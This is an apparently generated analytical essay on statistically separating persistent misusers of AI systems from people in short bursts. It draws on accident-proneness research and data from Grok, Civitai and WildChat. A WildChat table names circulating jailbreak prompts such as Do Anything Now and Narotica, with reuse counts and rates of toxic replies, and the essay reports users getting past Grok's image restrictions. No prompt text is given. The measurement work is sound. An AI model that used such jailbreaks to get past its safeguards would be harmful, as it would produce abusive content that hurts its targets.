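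One value of k cannot show how much bursts contribute to the concentration either. The 30-day 1/k of 2.34 in the first table would also fit a service with no bursts and a κ of 0.43. On that service, 1/k would still be 2.34 after a year instead of falling to 0.88. Records that follow the same people through more than one window are therefore much more informative.

### Repeated attempts in one session

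The model assumes that acts are independent given the user's current rate, but repeated attempts within a session break this assumption. Nerve cells can also depart from the Poisson benchmark. *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability* therefore divides the variance of spike counts into a part from changes in the firing rate and a part from irregular timing at a given rate, without requiring the second part to equal the mean count.

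For misuse, suppose that every session contains exactly b requests and that the analyst counts requests. The chance term is then b × mT instead of mT, which raises the measured 1/k by

(b − 1)/(mT).

This addition also shrinks as the window lengthens, but unlike the burst term, it depends on how common misuse is. With 2 acts every 30 days and ten requests in each session, it raises the 30-day 1/k from 2.34 to 6.84 and the one-year figure from 0.88 to about 1.25. When misuse is rare, it can be far larger than the other terms. Users of the rotating service average only 0.052 acts a year, in batches of ten, so the addition to the one-year 1/k is about 173, which accounts for the whole of the service's one-year k of about 0.006.

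Counting each session as a single act removes this term. The correction matters most when acts are rare and the observation period is short, as in a weekly table of a serious but uncommon kind of misuse.

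## What data can tell persistent misusers from people in a burst?

Statisticians faced this problem a century ago with factory accidents. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) examined accidents among women who made six-inch shells during the First World War. Over five weeks, more of the women had no accidents, and more had at least three, than chance alone could explain.

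| Accidents in five weeks | Women observed | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

Greenwood and Yule considered two explanations. The women might have differed from the start in their liability to accidents, or they might have started equal, with each accident changing a woman's later risk. They showed that the first explanation leads to the negative binomial distribution if liabilities follow a gamma distribution, which they chose for convenience. They also derived a general formula for the second, but it was too laborious to be much use. A cruder formula, which assumed that a first accident raised the risk of more, also passed their test of fit on these women. They rejected it as a theory because it implied that one woman's accident reduced everyone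 else's risk.

The good fit of the negative binomial seemed to favour lasting differences, and the idea of the "accident-prone" worker became popular. But the second explanation can lead to exactly the same distribution. *Accident Proneness* (Haight, 2001), a history of the idea, credits Irwin with a proof in 1941, and William Feller made the same point in 1943. Arbous and Kerrich analysed such a process in 1951 as the "burnt fingers" model. Jerzy Neyman (1979) recalled in *Some Memorable Incidents in Probabilistic/Statistical Studies* that he and Grace Bates had "a little shock" when they did the calculation themselves.

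In the first section's example, misuse counts with a mean of 2 a month and a k of 0.5 came from lasting differences between users. Suppose instead that all users start the month with the same rate, 0.8 acts a month, and that every act raises a user's rate by 1.6 acts a month. The counts then have the same mean, the same k and the same 45% of users with no acts. Nobody can tell from that month's totals which process produced them, however many users the totals cover. Kemp and Kemp (2005), in *Accident Proneness*, list five competing models of accidents, including one based on "spells", which resemble bursts, and note that more than one of them can produce the same distribution of counts.

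### What a second window adds

Neyman's remedy was to count each person's accidents in the following year as well. In the example above, lasting differences between people would again produce an average of 2 acts in the second month, while a process in which each act makes further acts more likely would produce an average of 10.

Observing users over more windows cannot always separate persistent misusers from people in a burst. Suppose that a user's rate after y acts in t months is (0.5 + y)/(0.25 + t), so that each act raises the rate but the effect weakens with time. The same formula gives the best estimate of a user's rate in the model with lasting differences between users. The two processes therefore give every possible record the same probability, and no number of windows can separate them. Real misuse is very unlikely to follow this rule exactly, but a process that came close to it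 would be hard to rule out.

A second window is more useful for separating lasting differences from bursts. The relevant quantity is the covariance, which is positive if people with above-average counts in one window tend to have above-average counts in the other. In the previous section's model, a user's persistent rate contributes to both windows in full, while a burst contributes to both only if it lasts long enough. If each window has length T and the gap between them is G, then

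covariance/(mT)² = 1/κ + (1/k0) × [(1 − e^(−T/τ))/(T/τ)]² × e^(−G/τ).

The squared bracket averages the burst's decay over all pairs of moments in the two windows, and the last factor accounts for the decay during the gap. The chance term from the single-window variance is absent because chance variation in one window is independent of chance variation in the other. Repeated attempts within a session also contribute nothing, unless a session crosses the boundary between windows.

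With the values borrowed from the epidemic model (κ = 2, k0 = 0.4 and τ = 30 days), the right-hand side is about 1.50 for adjacent 30-day months. It falls to 0.87 for months one and three, 0.64 for months one and four, and 0.51 for months one and seven, which have 150 days between them. Persistent differences contribute 0.50 in every case. An analyst who compared adjacent months and attributed all the covariance to persistent misusers would overstate their contribution threefold.

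The way the covariance falls also gives the correlation time, τ. The covariance drops by 0.63 between the first two of these figures and by 0.23 between the next two, and the ratio of the drops, 0.37, is e^(−T/τ). In principle, four monthly counts per person are enough to estimate κ, k0 and τ, although estimates from real data would need many users and a stable service.

Leaving a gap between two short windows is much quicker than lengthening a single window. In the previous section, a window had to last about eight years before 1/k came within 10% of its long-run value. With two 30-day months and 90 days between them, the covariance comes within 10% of its long-run value in records spanning only 150 days. But this works only if the gap is much longer than a burst. If τ were 300 days, the covariance after a 150-day gap would still be 1.87, almost four times the persistent part.

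### Forecasting a later count

Suppose we want to forecast a person's count in a later window from their count in an earlier one, using a straight line:

forecast = mean + B × (earlier count − mean).

The average squared error of this forecast is the variance of the later count, minus 2B times the covariance, plus B² times the variance of the earlier count. It is smallest when

B = covariance/variance of the earlier count.

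If B is 1, the forecast equals the earlier count, and if B is 0, it equals the average for everyone. Values in between produce regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme count to have a less extreme one later. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, proved that the best forecast is a straight line when lasting differences follow a gamma distribution. With bursts, a curve might do somewhat better.

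If the mean on a service is 5 acts per user per month and one user has just committed 25 in a month, simple extrapolation predicts 25 in every later month. The next table compares that forecast with the forecasts for three services that have the same single-month mean and variance, and therefore the same k of 0.43.

| Source of the variation between users | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
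| Persistent differences only | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Both, with the values above | 16.8 | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Bursts only, with τ = 30 days | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.1 |

Even if rates never change, the forecast is 23.4 rather than 25, because chance has probably raised such a high count a little. With both kinds of variation, B is 0.59 for the next month and 0.20 for month seven. The forecast of 9 for month seven is still well above average, so the 25 acts are some evidence of the user's long-run habits. But by then, a provider that expected a ban to prevent 25 acts a month would be greatly overestimating its effect.

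The next month's count alone is a poor test of persistence. The forecasts for the second and third services differ by less than two acts in month two, but in month seven one forecast is almost twice the other.

Chance matters more when misuse is rare. With a mean of 0.05 acts a month and the same κ, k0 and τ, B is only 0.07 for the next month, so the forecast for a user with five acts would be about 0.4 acts. A real service probably has a smaller κ, which would raise B, so it is better to estimate B from linked records than to borrow it.

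### Two windows in accident records

Haight describes an early study, published by Adelstein in 1952, that followed the same South African railway shunters over several years. They did dangerous work in fairly similar conditions. The men with the most accidents in their first year did not differ significantly from the others in their average over the next three years. Chance could explain the injuries of the first five years, but the 122 men with eleven years of records showed stronger signs of lasting differences. The first-year result therefore does not prove that the men were all alike, because a year's count can be too noisy to identify people whose rates differ.

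Larger samples of drivers give a clearer picture. Venezian, in *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents*, tabulated the accidents of 54,165 Californians in two consecutive three-year periods. These averages follow from the table:

| Accidents in 1969–71 | Drivers | Average accidents in 1972–74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,113 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 6,249 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 707 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 83 | 0.55 |

Drivers with three accidents in the first period had about a fifth as many in the second, yet that was four times as many as drivers who had none in the first. The covariance between the periods divided by the product of their means is 0.71, compared with a 1/k of 0.78 within the first period and 0.90 within the second. Most of the overdispersion therefore carried over between periods, which suggests that it came mainly from differences between drivers that lasted for years.

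Venezian also applied a test that does not assume a gamma distribution. If drivers' relative rates are stable, each of a driver's accidents is about equally likely to fall in either of two similar periods, so about half of the drivers with two accidents should have one in each period. In California, 958 drivers did, compared with the 1,014 predicted. The full test did not rule out stable rates.

The test clearly rejected stable rates in North Carolina's records of more than 2.5 million drivers. Among 21-year-olds with two accidents in two years, 1,767 had one in each year, compared with the 2,001 expected if rates were stable. Among drivers aged 60 and over with two accidents, for whom each period was two years long, 3,878 had one in each period, compared with an expected 4,079. In both groups, the two accidents fell in the same period more often than expected. Bursts would produce this pattern,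 but an after-effect of each accident could too.

A persistent rate need not reflect a lasting trait. A driver may have many accidents because they drive badly or because they drive a lot. Venezian's rough estimates suggest that differences in mileage could account for at least a quarter of the variance in drivers' accident rates. Similarly, a persistent misuser of an AI system may be a very heavy user whose requests include an ordinary proportion of forbidden ones. To check this, an analyst needs each person's total use in each window as well as their misuse acts.

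### When one act leads to another

The remaining possibility is that an act itself raises the person's later rate, which is called state dependence. A user who discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, may misuse the model more often because they now know how. *On the Relationship of Past and Future Participation in Delinquency* (Nagin and Paternoster, 1991) describes the same ambiguity in crime. People who have offended before are more likely to offend again, perhaps because the first offence weakened their inhibitions or because they had a stronger propensity all along.

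Whether one act of misuse causes others affects how much harm a safeguard prevents. If each act directly causes half an additional act on average, and those acts cause others in turn, one initial act leads to an average total of two, including itself. Stopping the first act would prevent both. If the two acts had a common outside cause, such as a quarrel, stopping the first might not prevent the second.

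Economists met the same problem in studies of work. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, drew a direct parallel between the accidents Bates and Neyman studied and records of employment and unemployment. Heckman's approach uses panel data, which follow the same people over time, to estimate the effect of past events together with lasting differences between people that the analyst cannot observe. Simpler models use a person's past record as a stand-in for those differences, which treats the record as a cause when it may only reflect them. Nakamura and Nakamura (1985) quote Heckman's conclusion, from simulations, that such models give "exceedingly poor" forecasts of people moving in and out of work.

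Most records also begin partway through a person's history. Someone's behavior in the first recorded month may already reflect earlier acts, and the effect of those acts can then look like a lasting difference between that person and others. AI providers can often see an account from its first day, but not what its owner did with another account or another company's model.

Nagin and Paternoster used a survey with three waves, the fewest that allow a simple check on whether each person's rate of offending is fixed. The check compares people who offended in the first wave but not the second with people who offended in the second but not the first. If everyone's rate is fixed, the two groups should be equally likely to offend in the third wave. If the second group is more likely to, recent behaviour matters beyond any fixed differences between people.

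That check still cannot separate state dependence from bursts, because both make recent acts more informative than old ones. Longer records help only up to a point. If an act raises a person's rate and the effect fades exponentially, the covariance between windows has the same form as in the formula for bursts, so the analyst needs another kind of information.

Researchers can measure people's lasting characteristics directly. Mancino, Navarro and Rivers, in *Separating state dependence, experience, and heterogeneity in a model of youth crime*, did this for serious juvenile offenders, using psychometric tests of cognitive, social and emotional skills. They found evidence of both state dependence and lasting differences, and only small effects of accumulated experience. The result depends on how well the tests capture the lasting differences that affect offending.

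To avoid that problem, a provider could apply a stronger safeguard to a random half of accounts, remove it after a month, and compare the two groups' misuse afterwards. If misuse makes further misuse more likely, the group that had the safeguard should continue to misuse the system less. But this could also happen because the safeguard led people to stop trying or go elsewhere.

### An experiment on trolling

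Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested in an experiment whether circumstances can change people's rates of online abuse. They recruited 667 people for an online quiz followed by a discussion of a news article. Half got an easy quiz and averaged 11.2 correct answers out of 15. The others got a hard one and averaged 1.9, after which the program told most of them that they had done worse than average. A questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz had put people in a worse mood.

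The article argued that women should vote for Hillary Clinton. Half of the participants in each group saw a discussion that opened with three abusive or provocative comments, and the rest saw one that opened with three ordinary comments. Two experts then judged the participants' own comments without knowing which opening each participant had seen. They counted a comment as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or designed to provoke anger.

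Trolling made up 35% of participants' comments after the easy quiz and ordinary comments, and 68% after the hard quiz and hostile comments. With only the hard quiz or only the hostile comments, it was just under 50%. The researchers assigned people to conditions without regard to their past behaviour, so lasting differences between people cannot plausibly explain the gap. Many people's current rates of trolling therefore depend on their circumstances. However, the definition of trolling was broad and everyone had to post at least one comment, so the percentages don't measure how common trolling is elsewhere. Each person took part in only one session, so the experiment could not measure how long the effect lasts.

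Cheng and colleagues analyzed 16.5 million comments posted on CNN's website between December 2012 and August 2013. They measured trolling by the comments that other readers had flagged for abuse. About 26% of flagged comments came from users with no flagged comments in earlier discussions. That share includes the first flagged comments of persistent trolls, so it is weaker evidence for occasional trolls than it seems.

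Cheng and colleagues also compared pairs of users who had commented in the same discussion and had no previous flags. If one user received a flag there, that user's next comment in a different discussion had a 4.6% chance of being flagged, compared with 2.1% for the other user. The researchers thought that lasting differences between the users were unlikely to explain this, because neither had been flagged before.

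But two people with clean records can still have different persistent rates. Suppose that readers flag 11% of the comments from one tenth of users and 1% of everyone else's, and that these rates never change. Among users whose first five comments are clean, those flagged on the sixth have a 5.2% chance of being flagged on the seventh, compared with 1.6% for those not flagged on the sixth. Fixed differences between users can therefore produce a larger gap than the one on CNN, even if nobody has bursts.

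The timing of comments is better evidence of short-run change. After a flagged comment, a user's next comment was most likely to be flagged if it was posted within about five minutes, and the risk fell as the delay grew. But people with less self-control may also reply faster, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the same users at different times of day removes lasting differences between people, but the effect was small. Readers flagged 4.1% of these users' morning comments and 4.3% of their late-night ones.

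Finally, the researchers tested how well different kinds of information predicted whether a comment would be flagged. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random flagged comment above a random unflagged one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Earlier comments in the discussion | 0.74 |
| User's overall history of flags | 0.66 |
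| User's identity | 0.66 |
| User's most recent activity elsewhere | 0.60 |
| Topic of the article | 0.58 |
| Time of day and day of the week | 0.53 |
| Earlier comments and recent activity | 0.77 |
| Everything | 0.78 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that a person's situation explains trolling better than their character does, but their comparison favours the situation. It left out banned users, many of whom were probably persistent trolls. People also choose their discussions, so a hostile thread may attract those who already troll. And a user's recent activity, which the researchers treated as a sign of mood, also partly reflects how often they troll in the long run.

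Lasting differences between users can matter in the long run even if the AUC for a single comment is modest. In the example with two fixed kinds of user, knowing every user's exact rate would give an AUC of only 0.73, because most comments from the worst tenth of users still receive no flag. But if everyone comments equally often, that tenth would account for 55% of flagged comments, year after year.

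## What do data from deployed AI systems show about repeat misuse?

Distinguishing persistent misusers from people in a burst of misuse requires counts for the same people in two time windows separated by a gap. Nobody appears to have published such counts for an AI system. The most detailed user-level evidence comes from a 37-day study of Grok by Fontana and colleagues, which measured how unevenly cases were spread across users.

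### Who obtained sexualised images from Grok

Grok answers in public on X, and its profile page lists its latest replies. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, the researchers used ten accounts to visit that page at random times of day. Each visit returned about twenty recent conversations, for a total of just over 2 million. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them.

To test Qwen3.5, the AI model that flagged possible cases, three researchers labelled 200 conversations by hand. The model flagged about 98% of the requests for sexualised images that they had identified, but it also flagged many innocent requests, so a person reviewed everything it flagged. The 1,526 confirmed cases make up about 3% of the image conversations that the model could check.

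The 98% figure is probably too high for the full data, because the model had flagged half of the test conversations but only about 5% of all the conversations it checked. If one in every hundred unflagged conversations was a missed case, the true total would be about 470 higher.

| Group | Users | Confirmed cases | Cases per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asked Grok for an image | 19,998 | 1,526 | 0.08 |
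| Users with at least one case | 839 | 1,526 | 1.8 |
| Users with exactly one case | 669 | 669 | 1 |
| Repeat requesters (two or more) | 170 | 857 | 5.0 |
| The nine most active | 9 | 309 | 34 |

Repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active of them accounted for 20.3%. The other 161 repeat requesters averaged 3.4 cases each. The average of 0.08 cases per user therefore covers both about 19,000 people with no cases and nine people with dozens each.

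These totals also put an upper limit of about 0.01 on k. That is the value k would have if everyone within a group had the same number of cases, which would make the variance as small as possible. Leaving out the nine most active users raises the limit to about 0.06, so a study that happened to miss them would have found misuse to be much less concentrated.

Heavy use of Grok is unlikely to explain the nine users' 309 cases. The average image requester had about 2.5 image conversations in the sample. If sexualised images of real people had made up only the usual 3% of the nine users' conversations, they would have needed a fifth of all the image conversations in the sample to reach that total. They almost certainly made forbidden requests at a much higher rate than other users. But Fontana and colleagues do not report how many days each user was active, so the cases, an average of about 34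 per user, could have come from one weekend or from nearly every day of the study.

Some cases may be missing from users' records. The images had disappeared from 1,436 conversations before the model could check them, probably because users had deleted them or X had removed them. That is nearly as many conversations as there were confirmed cases, and forbidden images are presumably more likely to disappear than ordinary ones. If one of a user's two cases was lost, that user would appear to have made only one request. But the user counts also include 57 cases that may have been consensual, because the users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

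The period was also unusual because X had already restricted Grok's image generation. Misuse had surged around New Year, when about half of a sample of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced technical barriers to putting real people in revealing clothes. The 839 users had therefore got past both restrictions. Many casual misusers had probably given up by then, which would raise the share of repeat requesters, but there are no comparable data from before the restrictions.

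### Repeat cases from day to day

Fontana and colleagues also plotted the share of each day's cases that came from users with an earlier confirmed case. Over the whole period, 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) were a user's second or later case. Repeat requesters accounted for a substantial share of cases throughout, so their cases did not all come from one short burst.

The daily share of cases that come from people with an earlier case can stay steady even without persistent misusers. Suppose ten new people start every day, and each obtains one forbidden image a day for five days, then stops. From the fifth day on, 40 of the 50 daily cases come from people with an earlier case, so the share stays at 80%.

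The researchers could learn more from the data they already have by comparing each user's cases in the first 12 days with those in the last 12, leaving a gap of 13 days. With the κ and k0 borrowed from the epidemic model and a correlation time of 3 days, bursts would contribute almost nothing to the covariance between the two windows. With a correlation time of 30 days, they would contribute about 69% of it. A 37-day record is therefore long enough to distinguish lasting habits of misusing Grok from weekend-long bursts, but not from month-long ones.

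### What a partial sample hides

The sample contains an unknown fraction of Grok's public conversations. The researchers collected it after X declined their request for access under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

Partial sampling makes repeat misusers look like one-off misusers. Suppose everyone who misuses a system does so exactly five times, and each conversation has the same independent chance of being sampled.

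| Conversations sampled | Misusers who appear at all | Of these, the share who appear only once | Average cases per misuser who appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 16% | 2.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 98% | 1.0 |

If every misuser had misused the system five times and researchers sampled one conversation in ten, 80% of the misusers in the sample would appear to have done it only once. In the Delft study, 79.7% of users with a case had exactly one. The match is a coincidence, because nine users in the study averaged 34 cases each, which would be impossible if every user had five. But many of the 669 users with a single case may have had others that the researchers never saw.

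People who use Grok for ordinary purposes also often appear only once. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people on X use Grok to check claims and find context, found that most users in its data had prompted Grok only once.

Random sampling distorts k much less than it distorts the share of repeat requesters. Sampling one conversation in ten divides everyone's rate by ten, and in the model of misuse counts, k does not depend on how common misuse is. This holds only if the analyst includes people with no sampled cases of misuse. The 19,998 image requesters include many such people, but not those whose image requests all fell outside the sample.

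The researchers fetched conversations in batches, which could have the opposite effect on the share of repeat requesters. If all five of a person's requests fell within one batch, the sample would contain either all five or none, so that person would never appear to be a one-off misuser. But the batches were short. The researchers collected about 55,000 conversations a day, and Grok must have had at least that many, so twenty consecutive conversations would span about half a minute or less on average. Someone who rewrites a request by hand would rarely make two requests in that time, but someone who pastes the same request under several people's photos easily could.

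### A one-hour snapshot

An earlier analysis of Grok covered only one hour. *Grok'd*, an article by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit research group, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images that users posted on X between 10:59 and 11:59 on 7 January 2026, two days before the first restriction. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated wording, including dozens of nearly identical prompts. CIR counted requests whether or not Grok complied, while the Delft researchers counted only those that produced an image.

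CIR concluded that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse. It listed the apparent locations of the twenty most prolific accounts, but not how many requests each had made. It advised platforms to watch high-volume users most closely, especially those with a history of sexualised requests, and to set clear penalties for repeat offenders.

One hour of data cannot identify the people to whom the advice to watch high-volume accounts should apply. A single sitting can last an hour, so a list of the most active accounts mainly shows who was in the middle of one. If each of the twenty had one such sitting a month, the chance that at least one of them would be active in a given hour of the following week would be about 3%. If they each had one every day, many might be active in that hour. In either case, watching high-volume accounts makes sense for interrupting abuse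 in progress, but penalizing repeat offenders requires a longer record.

Account age is little help in identifying repeat misuse. Six of the twenty accounts had joined X in 2025 and the others were older, which weakened the analysts' suspicion that people were opening new accounts to avoid being held responsible. But Grok's image editing had only become available in December 2025, so even someone with a ten-year-old account could have misused it for only a few weeks. CIR acknowledged that its data were snapshots rather than evidence of sustained trends, and that searching by keyword had made the selection less representative.

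### Paid requests over a longer period

A longer record comes from Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models and post paid requests, called bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 requested deepfakes, which the paper defines as any generated images of real people. The most active 20% of requesters posted about 56% of the deepfake requests.

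The most active fifth of users with a case in the Delft study also had 56% of the cases, despite the much shorter window. This match does not show that concentration stays the same as the window lengthens, because the datasets differ in other ways. Only 24 of the 323 Civitai requests were sexual, and the site did not prohibit bounties for images of real people until August 2024, so many of the requests were not misuse at the time. Posting a bounty also costs money and takes more effort than replying to Grok.

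The top fifth's share of acts is a poor guide to persistence because it leaves out the people with no acts and the timing of the acts. On the rotating and fixed services from the first section, every misuser commits the same number of acts, so the top fifth of misusers account for exactly 20% of the acts on both. The Civitai bounties are dated, so two periods could be compared, but Ghosh and colleagues leave changes in concentration to future work.

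A count of requests can also miss persistent misuse. About 62% of the bounties asked for a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model to produce something new, such as a particular person's face. Someone who has a LoRA of a person's face can make images of that person for years, while the site records only the original request.

### Stable habits in ordinary use

Much longer records exist for ordinary conversations. In their six-month study of new Bing Copilot users, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the first three months of 2024. They selected about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 with 50 or more, so that heavy users would be well represented.

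The researchers divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of completed tasks rose by no more than 2%. People also used the chatbot for roughly 10% to 30% fewer purposes.

These results are weaker evidence against bursts than they seem, because they are averages over many people. The average stays flat if one person's use of a given kind rises as much as another's falls, and Hicke and Tomlinson note that people could be changing in different directions. On the rotating service, average misuse is the same every week of the year, although each misuser is active for only one week. Future heavy users' early conversations were already distinctive, which is better evidence that people differ in lasting ways.

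Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, reached a similar conclusion about how people phrase their requests. In 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users, each user's phrasing patterns formed early and quickly became stable. But a person can keep the same phrasing while switching between school essays and phishing emails. Neither study measured whether people who made forbidden requests kept making them.

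Some users persistently repeat one kind of request, although the evidence here comes from fiction, most of which is not misuse. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations in the public WildChat collection. Some users repeatedly asked for versions of the same story, in a few cases for months. One returned to a plot about a time-travelling news editor in more than 30 conversations.

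Heavy users strongly affected the totals. About 34% of all conversations involved fiction, but the share fell to 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user. The first figure describes the work the chatbot did, while the second comes closer to describing its users. Heavy users probably skew misuse totals too, and correcting for this requires knowing which conversations came from the same person.

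### What public chat logs leave out

Repeat misuse is difficult to measure in the two best-known public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, mostly from a website where visitors compared different chatbots. About 210,000 people took part, but the public version does not show which conversations came from the same person.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched English conversations with AI systems for insults, threats, sexual demands and attempts to override the model's rules. Of the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier one. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreak attempts contained only 2,199 different texts, and one template appeared 191 times. The copies could have come from a few people who pasted the same prompt every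 day or from many people who found it on the same website. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure differences between users with these data.

The collection does show strong clustering of hostile messages within a conversation. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that a message was hostile were about 27 times as high if the user's previous message had been hostile. The model could not account for differences between users, so this figure reflects both passing anger and habitual hostility. Attempts to override the rules followed a different pattern from insults. They were about twice as common in a user's first message as in the second, which suggests that many people had prepared a prompt, and so begun their burst of misuse, before the conversation started.

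*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Users didn't need an account, but the published data include scrambled internet addresses and some details of each user's browser, which help researchers guess which conversations came from the same user.

The researchers searched for seven jailbreak prompts circulating online. They counted how often each appeared, how many addresses it came from, and how often automatic filters classified the reply as toxic.

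| Jailbreak prompt | Occurrences | Addresses | Occurrences per address | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

Both explanations for copied prompts therefore apply here, because many addresses used each prompt and the average address used it several times. The two prompts that worked least often were also the ones people reused least. This would make sense if success encourages people to continue, but seven prompts are too few to establish it. Do Anything Now is also a general-purpose jailbreak, so it may often have worked without producing a toxic reply. The table gives no dates, so 18 uses of Narotica could have happened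 in one evening or over a year of regular use.

Some users' IP addresses changed mid-conversation, so Zhao and colleagues had to relax their matching rules to keep those conversations whole. Gupta and colleagues grouped 12,947 addresses into an estimated 10,082 users. Splitting one person's records across several addresses hides persistent misuse, just as multiple accounts do. Shared addresses can instead make it appear where there is none. If ten students each try a jailbreak once from the same university network, they look like one persistent misuser.

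Measures of repeat misuse can also be distorted when people leave a product. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined whether WildChat users repeatedly asked for things the chatbot could not do, such as opening a web link. People seemed to repeat some of these mistakes for a long time, but the researchers noted that this could depend on who stayed. Someone whose request visibly failed might give up on the chatbot, while someone who received a convincing but invented answer had a reason to return. Similarly, people whose misuse the model refuses may move to another company's product, so the log keeps only those it has helped. Misuse then looks more persistent among the remaining users than it was among everyone who tried, and the people who left appear to have stopped.

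Changes to the service can also create false bursts. The WildChat project suspended its GPT-4 chatbot to save money, so the chatbot received no traffic from July to October 2023. The share of toxic replies also fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models on 27 June 2023. A user who obtained forbidden material in May and none in August may therefore have wanted it just as much in both months.

Who counts as a repeat misuser depends partly on how messages are flagged. At least one of two automatic filters classified 10.46% of WildChat users' messages as toxic, but both filters flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers checked messages that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic. An analyst who relied on a single filter would therefore miss many toxic messages, and would count some people who sent several as having sent only one.

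## When does a per-user average misstate long-run harm?

A per-user average gives the right expected total if every act does the same amount of harm and conditions stay steady. Total harm is then

harm per act × users × acts per user per week × number of weeks,

however the acts are spread over people. If each act on the two imagined services costs a victim $100, both services cause $5.2 million of harm a year, although 5,200 people are responsible on the rotating service and only 100 on the fixed one. An analyst who only wants this total does not need to know k or the correlation time.

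For this purpose, the average is also better than the share of people with at least one act. Glynn and Buring (1996), in *Ways of measuring rates of recurrent events*, compared hospital admissions among people aged 65 to 99 in Boston and New Haven. Boston had 0.35 admissions per person in a year and New Haven had 0.20, so Boston's rate was 1.75 times as high. The share of people admitted at least once was 22% in Boston and 15% in New Haven, a ratio of only about 1.5. The share understates the difference because it ignores readmissions, which were much more common in Boston.

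Projecting a short-term average over a longer period requires steady conditions, which is a hard requirement to meet. Grok would have received about 14 million requests for abusive images a year at the rate the Centre for Information Resilience found in its one-hour snapshot, but X restricted image generation two days later. The number of users must also be counted over the same window as the average. If a service has one million users in a typical week but three million different users over a year, multiplying the weekly per-user average by three million and then by 52 gives three times the true total.

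When harm is proportional to the number of acts, most of it can still come from people who commit few of them. Rossow, Bogstrand and colleagues (2013), in *Associations between heavy episodic drinking and alcohol related injuries*, compared 413 injured patients in Oslo with 1,692 drinkers from a national survey. The risk of an alcohol-related injury rose roughly in a straight line with how often people got drunk. The 6.6% of drinkers who got drunk several times a month or more accounted for 41.6% of the injured patients, so most of the injured were people who got drunk less often. If the line were exactly straight, the average number of drunken evenings would be enough to predict the number of injuries.

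### Harm that needs accumulated help

Suppose a person can do no harm until they have had 50 forbidden answers, perhaps because making working malware takes that many. On the rotating service, each misuser gets ten answers in a year, so nobody reaches the threshold. On the fixed service, all 100 misusers reach it in the fifth week, even though the per-user average is 0.052 acts a year on both services.

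The threshold matters in this way only if help from different months adds up. If a person needs ten answers within a single week, 100 people reach the threshold every week on both services, and a weekly table is enough to count them. Whether help adds up depends on its kind, since saved code remains useful for months but a list of unpatched computers soon goes out of date.

Illicit distillation is a real example of harm that requires many exchanges. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. A single answer is almost worthless, but millions can improve the new model considerably. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, an average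 of fewer than 860 a day for each account. A per-account threshold could miss such an operation because the operator collects the answers from all the accounts.

The opposite error is also possible. Another account in the same report exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, but it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst who treated the account as one person would greatly overestimate how much help any one customer received.

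### Harm that grows faster than the count

Harm may also rise gradually but faster than the number of acts, for example if each answer makes the earlier ones more useful. Biologists call the mistake of ignoring such curved relationships the "fallacy of the average". Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, gives the example of an animal whose body temperature alternates between 21°C and 31°C. Its average metabolic rate is lower than that of an animal at a constant 26°C, because the curve relating metabolism to temperature bends downwards in that range. If a curve bends upwards, variation raises the average instead. Both effects follow from Jensen's inequality.

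Denny's approximation, applied to misuse, is

average harm ≈ harm at the average count + ½ × curvature × variance.

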